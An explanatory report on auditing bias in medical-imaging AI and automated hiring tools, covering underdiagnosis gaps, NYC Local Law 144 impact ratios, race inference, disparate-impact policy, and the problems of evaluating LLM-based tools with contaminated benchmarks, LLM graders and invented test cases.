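An underdiagnosis rate is calculated only among people who are ill, so prevalence alone doesn't change it. Prevalence affects the rate when the model can infer a patient's group and adjusts its scores accordingly, as with married and unmarried people in the Adult data.

Suppose that X-rays look clear, ambiguous or abnormal. Among ill patients of any age, 10% of X-rays look clear, 30% ambiguous and 60% abnormal. Among healthy patients, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Ambiguous images are equally common in ill and healthy patients, so they don't help tell the two apart, and the best estimate of a patient's chance of being healthy is the rate for their age group. If 30% of older patients and 60% of younger ones are healthy, a well-calibrated model scores ambiguous images at 30% for older patients and 60% for younger ones. At a threshold of 50%, it labels younger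 patients with ambiguous images "no finding" and older ones "ill".

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill / healthy | 700 / 300 | 400 / 600 |
| Ill patients marked "no finding" | 70 (10%) | 160 (40%) |
| Healthy patients marked as ill | 120 (40%) | 60 (10%) |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 28% | 23% |
| AUC within the group | 0.825 | 0.825 |

The X-rays are equally informative in both groups, and the predicted risks are correct. Yet the underdiagnosis rate is four times as high for younger patients, and the overdiagnosis rate is four times as high for older ones. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this kind of pattern, with the two error rates moving in opposite directions, as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The pattern rules out a model that is merely noisier for one group, but it doesn't show whether the model learned a prejudice or correctly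 adjusted for prevalence.

The example also reproduces another of their results. When they calculated the share of "no finding" results that were wrong, the gap tended to reverse, favouring women and younger patients. An auditor using that measure would have reported a different group as disadvantaged.

The same difficulty arises outside radiology. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes a model that underdiagnosed children from marginalised groups, although the original diagnostic tests had overdiagnosed children. The researchers thought the model probably failed some fairness tests because autism was highly prevalent in their sample.

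### Differences in how ill people are

CXRDetectAI's overall sensitivity depended on the mix of large and small pneumothoraces in its test set. The same applies to each group:

sensitivity for the group = Σ (share of the group's cases at each severity × sensitivity at that severity).

Suppose a tool finds 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones, regardless of the patient's group. If 80% of group A's cases are large and 50% of group B's are, its sensitivity is 88% for A and 77.5% for B. An auditor would find a gap of 10.5 percentage points, even though patients with pneumothoraces of the same size have the same chance of being found in either group.

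The mix of large and small cases can also hide a real gap. Suppose the tool is worse for group B at both sizes, finding 90% of large pneumothoraces and 50% of small ones. B's patients have trouble getting to a hospital and arrive late, so 90% of their cases are large, compared with half of A's. Overall sensitivity is then 86% for B and 77.5% for A, so the tool appears to work better for B only because B's patients waited longer for care.

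The mix of diseases in each group can also affect the gap. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their model missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion. In MIMIC-CXR, 16% of Black patients' scans show an effusion, compared with 27% of white patients'. If effusions are easy to recognise as disease, a model will mark a smaller share of ill white patients than of ill Black patients "no finding", even if it detects each disease equally well in both groups.

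### Resampling the test set

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. The team included all three critics. They trained a model on each of the two hospital collections and set its threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then resampled each test set so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rate. In the original test sets, Black patients were on average five to seven years younger than white patients.

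| Collection and output | Test set | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black | Sensitivity, white | Sensitivity, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Original | 19% | 25% | 75% | 80% |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | Resampled | 20% | 21% | 74% | 77% |
| CheXpert, no finding | Original | 20% | 23% | 79% | 84% |
| CheXpert, no finding | Resampled | 20% | 20% | 80% | 81% |
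| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | Original | 22% | 15% | 84% | 79% |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion | Resampled | 22% | 16% | 85% | 80% |
| CheXpert, effusion | Original | 21% | 16% | 77% | 71% |
| CheXpert, effusion | Resampled | 21% | 18% | 78% | 72% |

For "no finding", the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate. The gap between Black and white patients shrank from six points to one in MIMIC-CXR and from three to zero in CheXpert, so most of it came from differences in age and disease. A model trained on one hospital's images and tested on the other's produced nearly the same gaps as a model trained locally, which also suggests that the test patients were responsible. (Both collections come from US hospitals and used the same labelling software, so their training data could share a bias.)

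After resampling, the share of effusions that the models detected was still five or six percentage points lower in Black patients. AUC was also lower for Black patients in CheXpert (0.85 compared with 0.87), but slightly higher in MIMIC-CXR (0.90 compared with 0.89). The MIMIC-CXR model therefore ranked Black patients' images well but scored too many of those with an effusion below the threshold.

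Resampling leaves wrong labels in place and adds no new patients. In CheXpert, the 95% interval for Black patients' underdiagnosis rate narrowed from 21–24% to 19–20%, probably because the resampled test set contains many copies of the same scans. The study also compared patients by race and sex, while some of the largest gaps in the original work were between age groups.

Later research has done more to confirm that gaps exist than to explain them. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model on MIMIC-CXR and found underdiagnosis rates that differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that disease models encode age, race and sex, and linked this to unequal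 performance. But a model can encode race without using it. Glocker and colleagues predicted whether a patient was Black from a disease model's internal representation, and did equally well (AUC 0.78) using a network trained only on everyday photographs.

### Checking the labels

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), which two of the original researchers worked on, made the most direct check of the labels. A radiologist read 1,200 reports from MIMIC-CXR that the software had labelled "no finding", and the label was right for only 64.1% of them. Label accuracy differed significantly by age, but not by sex or ethnicity. It was lowest for people over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on older patients, so faulty labels may explain part of the age gap.

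This is some evidence against the idea that worse labels for Black patients caused the racial gap. But with roughly 400 reports per ethnic group, the check could easily have missed a difference of six points. The radiologist also saw only the written reports, so the check could not find disease that the original radiologist had overlooked. And the underdiagnosis rate is calculated from the scans labelled as showing disease, and the check did not cover those scans' reports.

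Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white patients in AUC or calibration, although Black patients had a higher underdiagnosis rate at a fixed threshold. They also compared the model's scores with deaths in hospital and length of stay, which don't depend on the labelling software. At the same score, patients whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "other" died more often and stayed longer. Length of stay also differed by age, but this may be because hospitals keep older patients longer.

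Better evidence would need a reference standard that doesn't depend on the original report, such as a same-day CT scan. To tell an underdiagnosis rate of 20% from one of 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 ill patients in each group. They would also have to account for doctors ordering CT scans for only some patients.

### Why an explained gap can still matter

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to the two letters in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Their original paper had already addressed prevalence. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when illness is less common in some groups, because a group whose illnesses the model misses more often is worse off whatever the reason. They were especially concerned with triage, where patients whom a tool marks as healthy wait longer to see a doctor.

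Resampling doesn't answer this argument, because it shows how the model would perform on Black and white patients if they had similar ages and diseases. At the Boston hospital they did not, and among patients with a recorded disease, the model marked 25% of Black patients and 19% of white patients "no finding". A hospital deciding whether the tool is safe for its patients needs these original figures, although a developer trying to repair the model needs the resampled ones.

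In the worked example, the hospital could reduce the harm without knowing anyone's age. If it required a score of at least 80% before marking an image "no finding", missed patients would fall from 160 to 40 among the young and from 70 to zero among the old, but radiologists would have to read 550 more of the 2,000 images promptly. Part of the measured gap comes from the choice of a 50% threshold, which treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, a judgment few doctors would accept.

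Separate thresholds for each group could equalise underdiagnosis exactly. Bernhardt and colleagues mention adjusting thresholds as one way to correct for differences in prevalence. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that this could create large gaps in overdiagnosis, and that the hospital would need to know each patient's group. Thresholds for small groups would be unreliable, and each added characteristic would multiply the number of thresholds needed. People also identify their race in ways that don't fit neatly into categories.

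Developers can train a model to have equal error rates across groups. Zhang and colleagues found that three training methods closed the gaps between ethnic groups when applied strongly enough, but that all three also lowered AUC for every group. No method improved results for the worst-served group more than balancing the training data did. The researchers concluded that some gaps should be left alone, for example where older patients' other illnesses make an X-ray harder to read. They suggest looking at how well a model performs for the group it serves worst, because a gap can close without helping any patient in that group.

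## Do audits that compare selection rates avoid the problem?

Comparing selection rates requires no outcome labels, so faulty labels can't distort the result. The auditor needs to know only who applied, whom the tool selected and which group each person belongs to. New York City built Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, around this kind of audit and began enforcing it in July 2023. The result still depends on whose applications the auditor counts, and the city leaves much of that choice to employers and auditors.

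### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30% / 40%, or 0.75. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

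A ratio of 0.75 is below the "four-fifths" threshold of 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and other federal agencies set this threshold in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", but the EEOC has called this "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*. The guidelines are not binding law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the EEOC can make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

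In a Title VII lawsuit, a statistical disparity has traditionally been only the first step. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the law does not require any specific action based on an audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply. In one sample audit in the city's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

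### What the ratio can and can't reveal

Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women in the first example would do the job well. The employer trained the tool on supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors gave good ratings to every suitable man but only three-quarters of the suitable women. A tool that reproduces those ratings perfectly selects 400 men and 300 women. It makes no errors for either sex when scored against those same ratings. An audit that compares selection rates would find an impact ratio of 0.75, which would at least prompt the auditor to ask why.

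However, a tool that picked 40% of each sex at random would have a ratio of 1.00 but would find only 160 of the 400 suitable people in each group. A low ratio doesn't prove the tool is at fault, either. If only 300 of the women were suitable, a tool that selected exactly the right people would also have a ratio of 0.75. The employer can rarely tell these cases apart, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. For the care-management tool, the impact ratio even made white patients look like the disadvantaged group.

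The ratio also depends on who applied. Suppose a job advertisement puts off all but the strongest women, so that the applicants are 100 women, 80 of them suitable, and 1,000 men, 400 of them suitable. A tool that selects 40% of each sex has a perfect ratio but rejects at least half of the suitable women. Local Law 144 doesn't cover tools that search a bank of résumés or decide whom to invite to apply, so an employer could use an unaudited tool to shape the pool.

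Some groups may be missing from the pool altogether, and an auditor can't calculate an impact ratio for a group with no candidates. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff used a commercial platform to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data contained none of them.

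For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144*, a paper on the rule's metrics, that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

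### Pooled data

An audit normally has to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. These can come from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool before, and the employers need not have been filling similar jobs. In this invented example, one employer's result disappears into the pool:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
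|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 100 (24%) | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 760 of 1,900 (40%) | 722 of 1,900 (38%) | 0.95 |
| Pooled data | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 746 of 2,000 (37%) | 0.93 |

The same tool can produce such different results because employers recruit for different jobs and set different cut-off scores. The employer in the first row could publish the 0.93 and comply with the law. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in the audits they read came from the employer that posted the audit.

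Pooling can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose one employer selects 60% of its applicants and another selects 20%, with no difference between men and women at either. If 800 of 1,000 men apply to the first employer, 800 of 1,000 women apply to the second, and everyone else applies to the other employer, the pooled selection rates are 52% for men and 28% for women, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.54.

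The Barcelona data contain a real case of the first kind. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at 0.786 times the men's rate. Staff made the final choices, so this figure reflects the whole process, not just the software. Galdón-Clavell, who heads a company that sells audits, argues that auditors should examine every stage of hiring. The gap between 0.786 and 0.8 is too small to mean much by itself, but the contrast with the overall result shows why separate figures for each type of job are useful.

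### Test data and small groups

If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the city defines as any data that isn't historical. The city has not said what counts as statistically significant and has set no standards for test data, though the published summary must explain where the data came from. Of the 44 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 16% used test data. One used applicant scores from a random-number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. With random scores and enough applicants, every ratio will be close to 1.00 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

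An auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's own sample audit, 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American women, and the tool selected seven of them. Their ratio is 0.789, the only one in the sample below 0.8, and the rule allows an auditor to omit it. Omitting it makes statistical sense, because one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But an employer with few applicants from a group could go years without publishing a ratio for that group. The auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio. Combining several years of data would make the ratio more reliable.

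### Applicants whose group is unknown

Many applicants decline to state their race or sex. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation and reports how many there were. The city forbids auditors from inferring the missing information.

Suppose a tool selected 320 of 800 men and 272 of 800 women, so the women's selection rate was 0.85 times the men's. Another 400 applicants left the question about sex blank, and the tool selected 80 of them. If 300 of those 400 were women, of whom the tool selected 45, and 100 were men, of whom it selected 35, the ratio changes. The true selection rates are then 28.8% for women and 39.4% for men, a ratio of 0.73, so the tool passes the audit only because these 400 applicants were left out.

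Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference such gaps could make. If *x* applicants are of unknown group, the selection rate for any one group lies between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*).

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 22.7% to 56%. Dividing by the men's recorded rate of 40% gives a ratio between 0.57 and 1.40.

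Of the published audits, 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more than half. Where the number of applicants with missing data was available, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure is an extreme case, since those applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

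### What employers have published

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires employers to give applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same tool, even the same language model, and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders can't check. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

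Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8. Auditors omitted another 20% of ratios under the 2% rule, mostly for Indigenous groups. The tools may have selected people from different groups at similar rates, but Wright and colleagues suspect that employers are more likely to publish flattering results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that posts a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and its lawyers may consider the city's fines the smaller risk.

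In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection of 116 audits, published up to November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because an audit that covers every category in the city's sample contains 23 ratios, so low ratios can be rare while audits with at least one are common. With so many comparisons, some involving only a few people, chance will also push some ratios below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. Auditors also calculated the ratio inconsistently. The rule requires dividing by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did.

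### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. City staff had identified one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

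In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that these concerned the quality and independence of the audits, their data and methods, and how companies had posted them. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits. All 32 companies had published something, so the review can't show how many other companies should have published an audit but did not.

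The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more closely. But it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, even though applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know the employer uses.

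### Inferring race from names and addresses

Lenders and insurers often have no record of their customers' race. US law generally forbids lenders to ask about it outside mortgages and a few other cases. Auditors can estimate it by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames with figures on neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group).

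Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that four in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans live in a certain neighbourhood. Multiplying each percentage by the matching neighbourhood rate gives weights of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so a person with that surname who lives there has a 1.6 / 2.2, or 73%, chance of being Black. Some versions of this method also use first names.

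Mistakes in estimating applicants' race can shrink a gap or widen it. Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants, and the auditor mistakes 20% of each group for members of the other.

| | Approval rate, white | Approval rate, Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Inferred groups, mistakes unrelated to approval | 76% | 64% | 0.84 |
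| Inferred groups, mistakes related to approval | 88% | 52% | 0.59 |

In the second row, the auditor's mistakes mix the two groups and make them look more alike. In the third row, the Black applicants the auditor mistakes for white live in richer, mostly white areas, and the lender approves 90% of them. The white applicants the auditor mistakes for Black live in poorer areas, and the lender approves 50% of them. These mistakes add applicants with a high approval rate to the white group and applicants with a low approval rate to the Black group, so the measured gap grows.

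An auditor can count each person fractionally, for example as 73% Black and 27% white, instead of assigning them to one group. The estimated approval rates are then right if approval is unrelated to race among people who share a surname and a neighbourhood. But if a loan officer meets two such people and turns down only the Black applicant, that condition fails, and fractional counting would understate the gap. Asking a random sample of customers to state their race would show how large the errors are and whether they are correlated with approval.

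A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft rule that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. A statistically significant difference in approval rates of at least five percentage points between racial groups would lead to further testing. If an insurer's estimates were as poor as those in the second row of the table, a true gap of eight points would be measured as 4.8 points and would not lead to further testing. The draft was still not final in October 2025. That month, Colorado extended its separate rules on how insurers govern their algorithms to cover car and health insurance as well as life insurance.

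### Federal policy on disparate impact

Comparisons of selection rates matter in US law because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful for its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Trump administration is abandoning this doctrine. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The EEOC then sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review). The Federal Trade Commission has also renounced disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

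The EEOC also proposed in July to stop requiring employers to report the race and sex of their workers (EEOC, 2026), and its commissioners approved the change 2–1 in December, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so hiring audits can continue without them. But New York City's rule takes its race and sex categories from the federal form, and the city may have to write its own.

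Title VII and Local Law 144 remain in force, and applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. The Supreme Court is due to hear a disparate-impact case that could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*, and its ruling may change what applicants have to prove.

### The argument over selection rates

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent, and so push them to consider race when hiring. The impact ratio does create that kind of incentive. In the first example, the employer could raise the ratio from 0.75 to 1.00 by selecting 100 more women. If only 300 of the women were suitable, the additional 100 would all be unsuitable.

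Burrows (2026), the former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A rule based on intent is also hard to apply to software, because the employer who bought the tool trained on supervisors' ratings may not have known that it underrated women.

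The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow some claims based on effects, but it would presume that selection procedures are related to the job and hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Supervisors' ratings are obviously related to the job, so an employer would probably not be liable for using the biased tool.

A selection-rate ratio of 0.75 can come from biased ratings or from a real difference between the applicants, so both sides can cite it. It is weak evidence for a verdict but a good reason to check whether the labels the tool learned from measure job performance. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to check the labels. As federal agencies withdraw, that work will fall mostly to state and city agencies and to applicants who sue.

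## What changes with large language models and other general-purpose models?

An employer that suspects a hiring tool learned from biased ratings can ask the vendor for them, but a vendor that built its tool on a large language model (LLM) may have none. An LLM learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, and its developer then trains it further to follow instructions. Companies build many products on such general-purpose models, also called foundation models. A vendor can turn one into a résumé screener by writing a page of instructions, without collecting any training data.

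### A model the vendor did not train

A vendor that builds on another company's model usually can't inspect that model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a device maker may have limited access to proprietary information about the underlying model, even though that model can determine when the device refuses to answer. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, says makers often know little about the training datasets. MedTech Dive reported from a 2024 FDA advisory meeting that even the model's developer may not know everything in such a large dataset. A vendor in this position can't check the labels, remove a proxy feature or retrain the model on a different mix of people, so it can only test the model's outputs.

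A flaw in one model can also affect many products built on it. If five employers use unrelated tools that each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants, and the errors are independent, all five will reject one suitable applicant in 100,000. If the tools all run on the same model and make the same errors, all five will reject one in ten. Choosing tools built on different companies' models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

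The outputs are also harder to score. An X-ray tool gives a number, but an LLM writes a paragraph, and it may write a different one when asked again. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, gives the example of an assistant for clinical research software that offers fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small community sites. Neither site gets a wrong answer, so a test that counts errors would miss the difference. Zhou also points out that the model's provider can release a new version that changes the product's behaviour even though the vendor has not changed its own code. Earlier test results then no longer describe the current product.

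### Test questions the model has already seen

Benchmark contamination is a form of leakage in which test questions, often with their answers, are in the training data. It is hard to avoid when developers train on much of the public internet and many benchmarks are public. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and gets those right with probability *m*, and its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is *a*, then

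measured accuracy = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*.

Contamination, where test cases appear in a model's training data, can inflate the model's score. If 40% of the test cases were in the training data, and the model is right about 95% of those and 70% of the rest, it scores 80%. Contamination can also hide a gap between groups. If a model is right about 80% of unfamiliar cases in group A and 60% in group B, but has memorised the answers to half of the published test cases from group B and none from group A, it scores 80% on both.

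Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, though the search may miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the exact wording of a question, or write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did both in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and it tended to fall further for models that assigned higher probability to the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

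Accuracy can fall much further when researchers alter a question instead of replacing it. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 altered questions that a clinician confirmed still made sense. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by 38 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

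Questions whose correct answer is "none of the other answers" are harder for both models and people, because they have to reject every specific diagnosis on offer instead of recognising the right one. A fall of 38 points therefore doesn't mean that the model had memorised 38% of the questions. Newly written questions measure contamination more cleanly, provided they are as difficult as the old ones. Both experiments used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current products, though the method can still be used to test them.

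### Models that grade other models

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers often have another LLM grade the answers. As with faulty test labels, a grader that makes the same mistakes as the tool will mark them as correct. Suppose a tool gives inadequate advice about pain to 100 of 1,000 patients in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. The grader flags 90 of the bad answers in A but only 100 in B, because it is biased in the same way as the tool and treats group B's reports of pain as exaggerated. The measured error rates are 9% and 10%, which hides most of the gap between the true rates of 10% and 20%.

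Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that LLM graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. They measured similarity by how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. Choosing a grader from a different company is sensible, but given the correlations that Kim and colleagues measured, it doesn't make the grader's errors independent.

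Human labels can correct an LLM grader's bias, but the grader may save less human labeling than developers hope. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary from a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, suggests having people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and training an LLM to judge the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on such savings in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. To match the precision of 10,000 human labels, a developer would need at least 5,000. A much more accurate grader could save more, but the developer would need separate human labels for each group to confirm that accuracy.

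### Invented patients

Developers can also have a model write the test cases, which is appealing when a group is rare in the records. A model can produce a thousand cases from that group in an afternoon, but they will reflect what the model associates with such patients.

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write typical cases of various diseases. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, about 97% of the invented patients were Black. The disease is more common among Black Americans, who make up about an eighth of the population, but even if they were three times as likely as other Americans to have it, they would be only 30% of patients. A test set of 1,000 such cases would contain about 30 patients who were not Black, and a measured sensitivity of 85% for them would have a margin of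 error of 13 percentage points.

A simulated population can have the right demographic proportions and still get the details wrong. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to simulate voters in US presidential elections, varying how much of each voter's description came from population statistics and how much the model made up. The more the model made up, the further the results moved to the left. When it wrote full life stories, the Democrats won every state. The added detail made individual voters more lifelike but the electorate as a whole less realistic. A set of invented patients could have the same problem. It might include the right number of older women but give them the wrong symptoms, and a clinician reading the cases one at a time might find each of them plausible.

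Innolitics has proposed combining invented cases with an LLM that supplies the correct answers, and rerunning the test every night. That should detect a sudden change in the underlying model. It would probably miss a bias that the tool, the invented cases and the LLM's answers had shared from the start. Invented cases are more useful for checks that don't depend on realistic frequencies, such as whether a device tells every patient with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

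### A chest X-ray model compared with radiologists

CheXzero, a foundation model that reads images, learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports on them, without separate disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it scores whether an image better fits a sentence stating that the patient has pneumonia or one stating that the patient doesn't. In theory, training without separate labels gives labelling errors less chance to influence the model. But the reports record the radiologists' judgments, so a disease they overlooked is missing from the text too.

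*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for an enlarged central chest, fluid around the lungs and lung opacity. However, its rates of missed disease differed more between men and women, older and younger patients, and Black and white patients than the radiologists' rates did on average. The difference was especially large between white men and Black women.

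The size of these gaps is much less certain than the P-values and confidence intervals imply. Only about 5% of the images in the full CheXpert collection show Black patients, so 666 images with the same mix would include about 36, and fewer still with any given disease. Yet the reported P-values are as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶. They probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images, and researchers can take as many resamples as they like without adding a patient. In a Spanish collection, the model missed multiple nodules 24 percentage points more often in one sex than in the other, with a confidence interval less than four points wide. Only 102 images showed the condition, and a sample that small would normally give a margin of error of roughly ten points or more in either direction.

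The comparison may also overstate the radiologists' accuracy, because the reference standard came from other radiologists who read the same images and may have missed the same disease.

On 480 images balanced by sex, age and race, a simple classifier using the CheXzero model's internal representation identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did barely better than guessing. CheXzero may not use race to diagnose disease, but if it did, a radiologist checking its work could not see the information it was using.

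Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional model that was trained on disease labels and was about as accurate. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on images from the Boston hospital that supplied its training data, but the conventional model generally had smaller gaps on four outside collections. A buyer who saw only the Boston results would have picked the model that was usually less fair elsewhere. Adding the patient's group to the sentence given to CheXzero ("The female patient has pneumonia") narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

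### Changing only the person's identity

With text, unlike X-rays, an auditor can take one case, change only the patient's stated race, sex or income, and compare the model's answers. Because everything else is identical, differences in age or severity between real groups can't explain a change in the answers, and the auditor doesn't need a reference standard to detect one.

The test also needs far fewer cases. Telling a sensitivity of 85% from one of 80% takes about 900 sick people per group. If the auditor instead runs each case under both identities, and the tool misses 6% of cases only under the second identity and 1% only under the first, about 220 cases are enough for the same power, because most cases give the same answer both times and add no noise. But the auditor should also run identical prompts twice. If 5% of answers change even then, a change in 6% of them after an identity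 swap is hardly evidence of bias.

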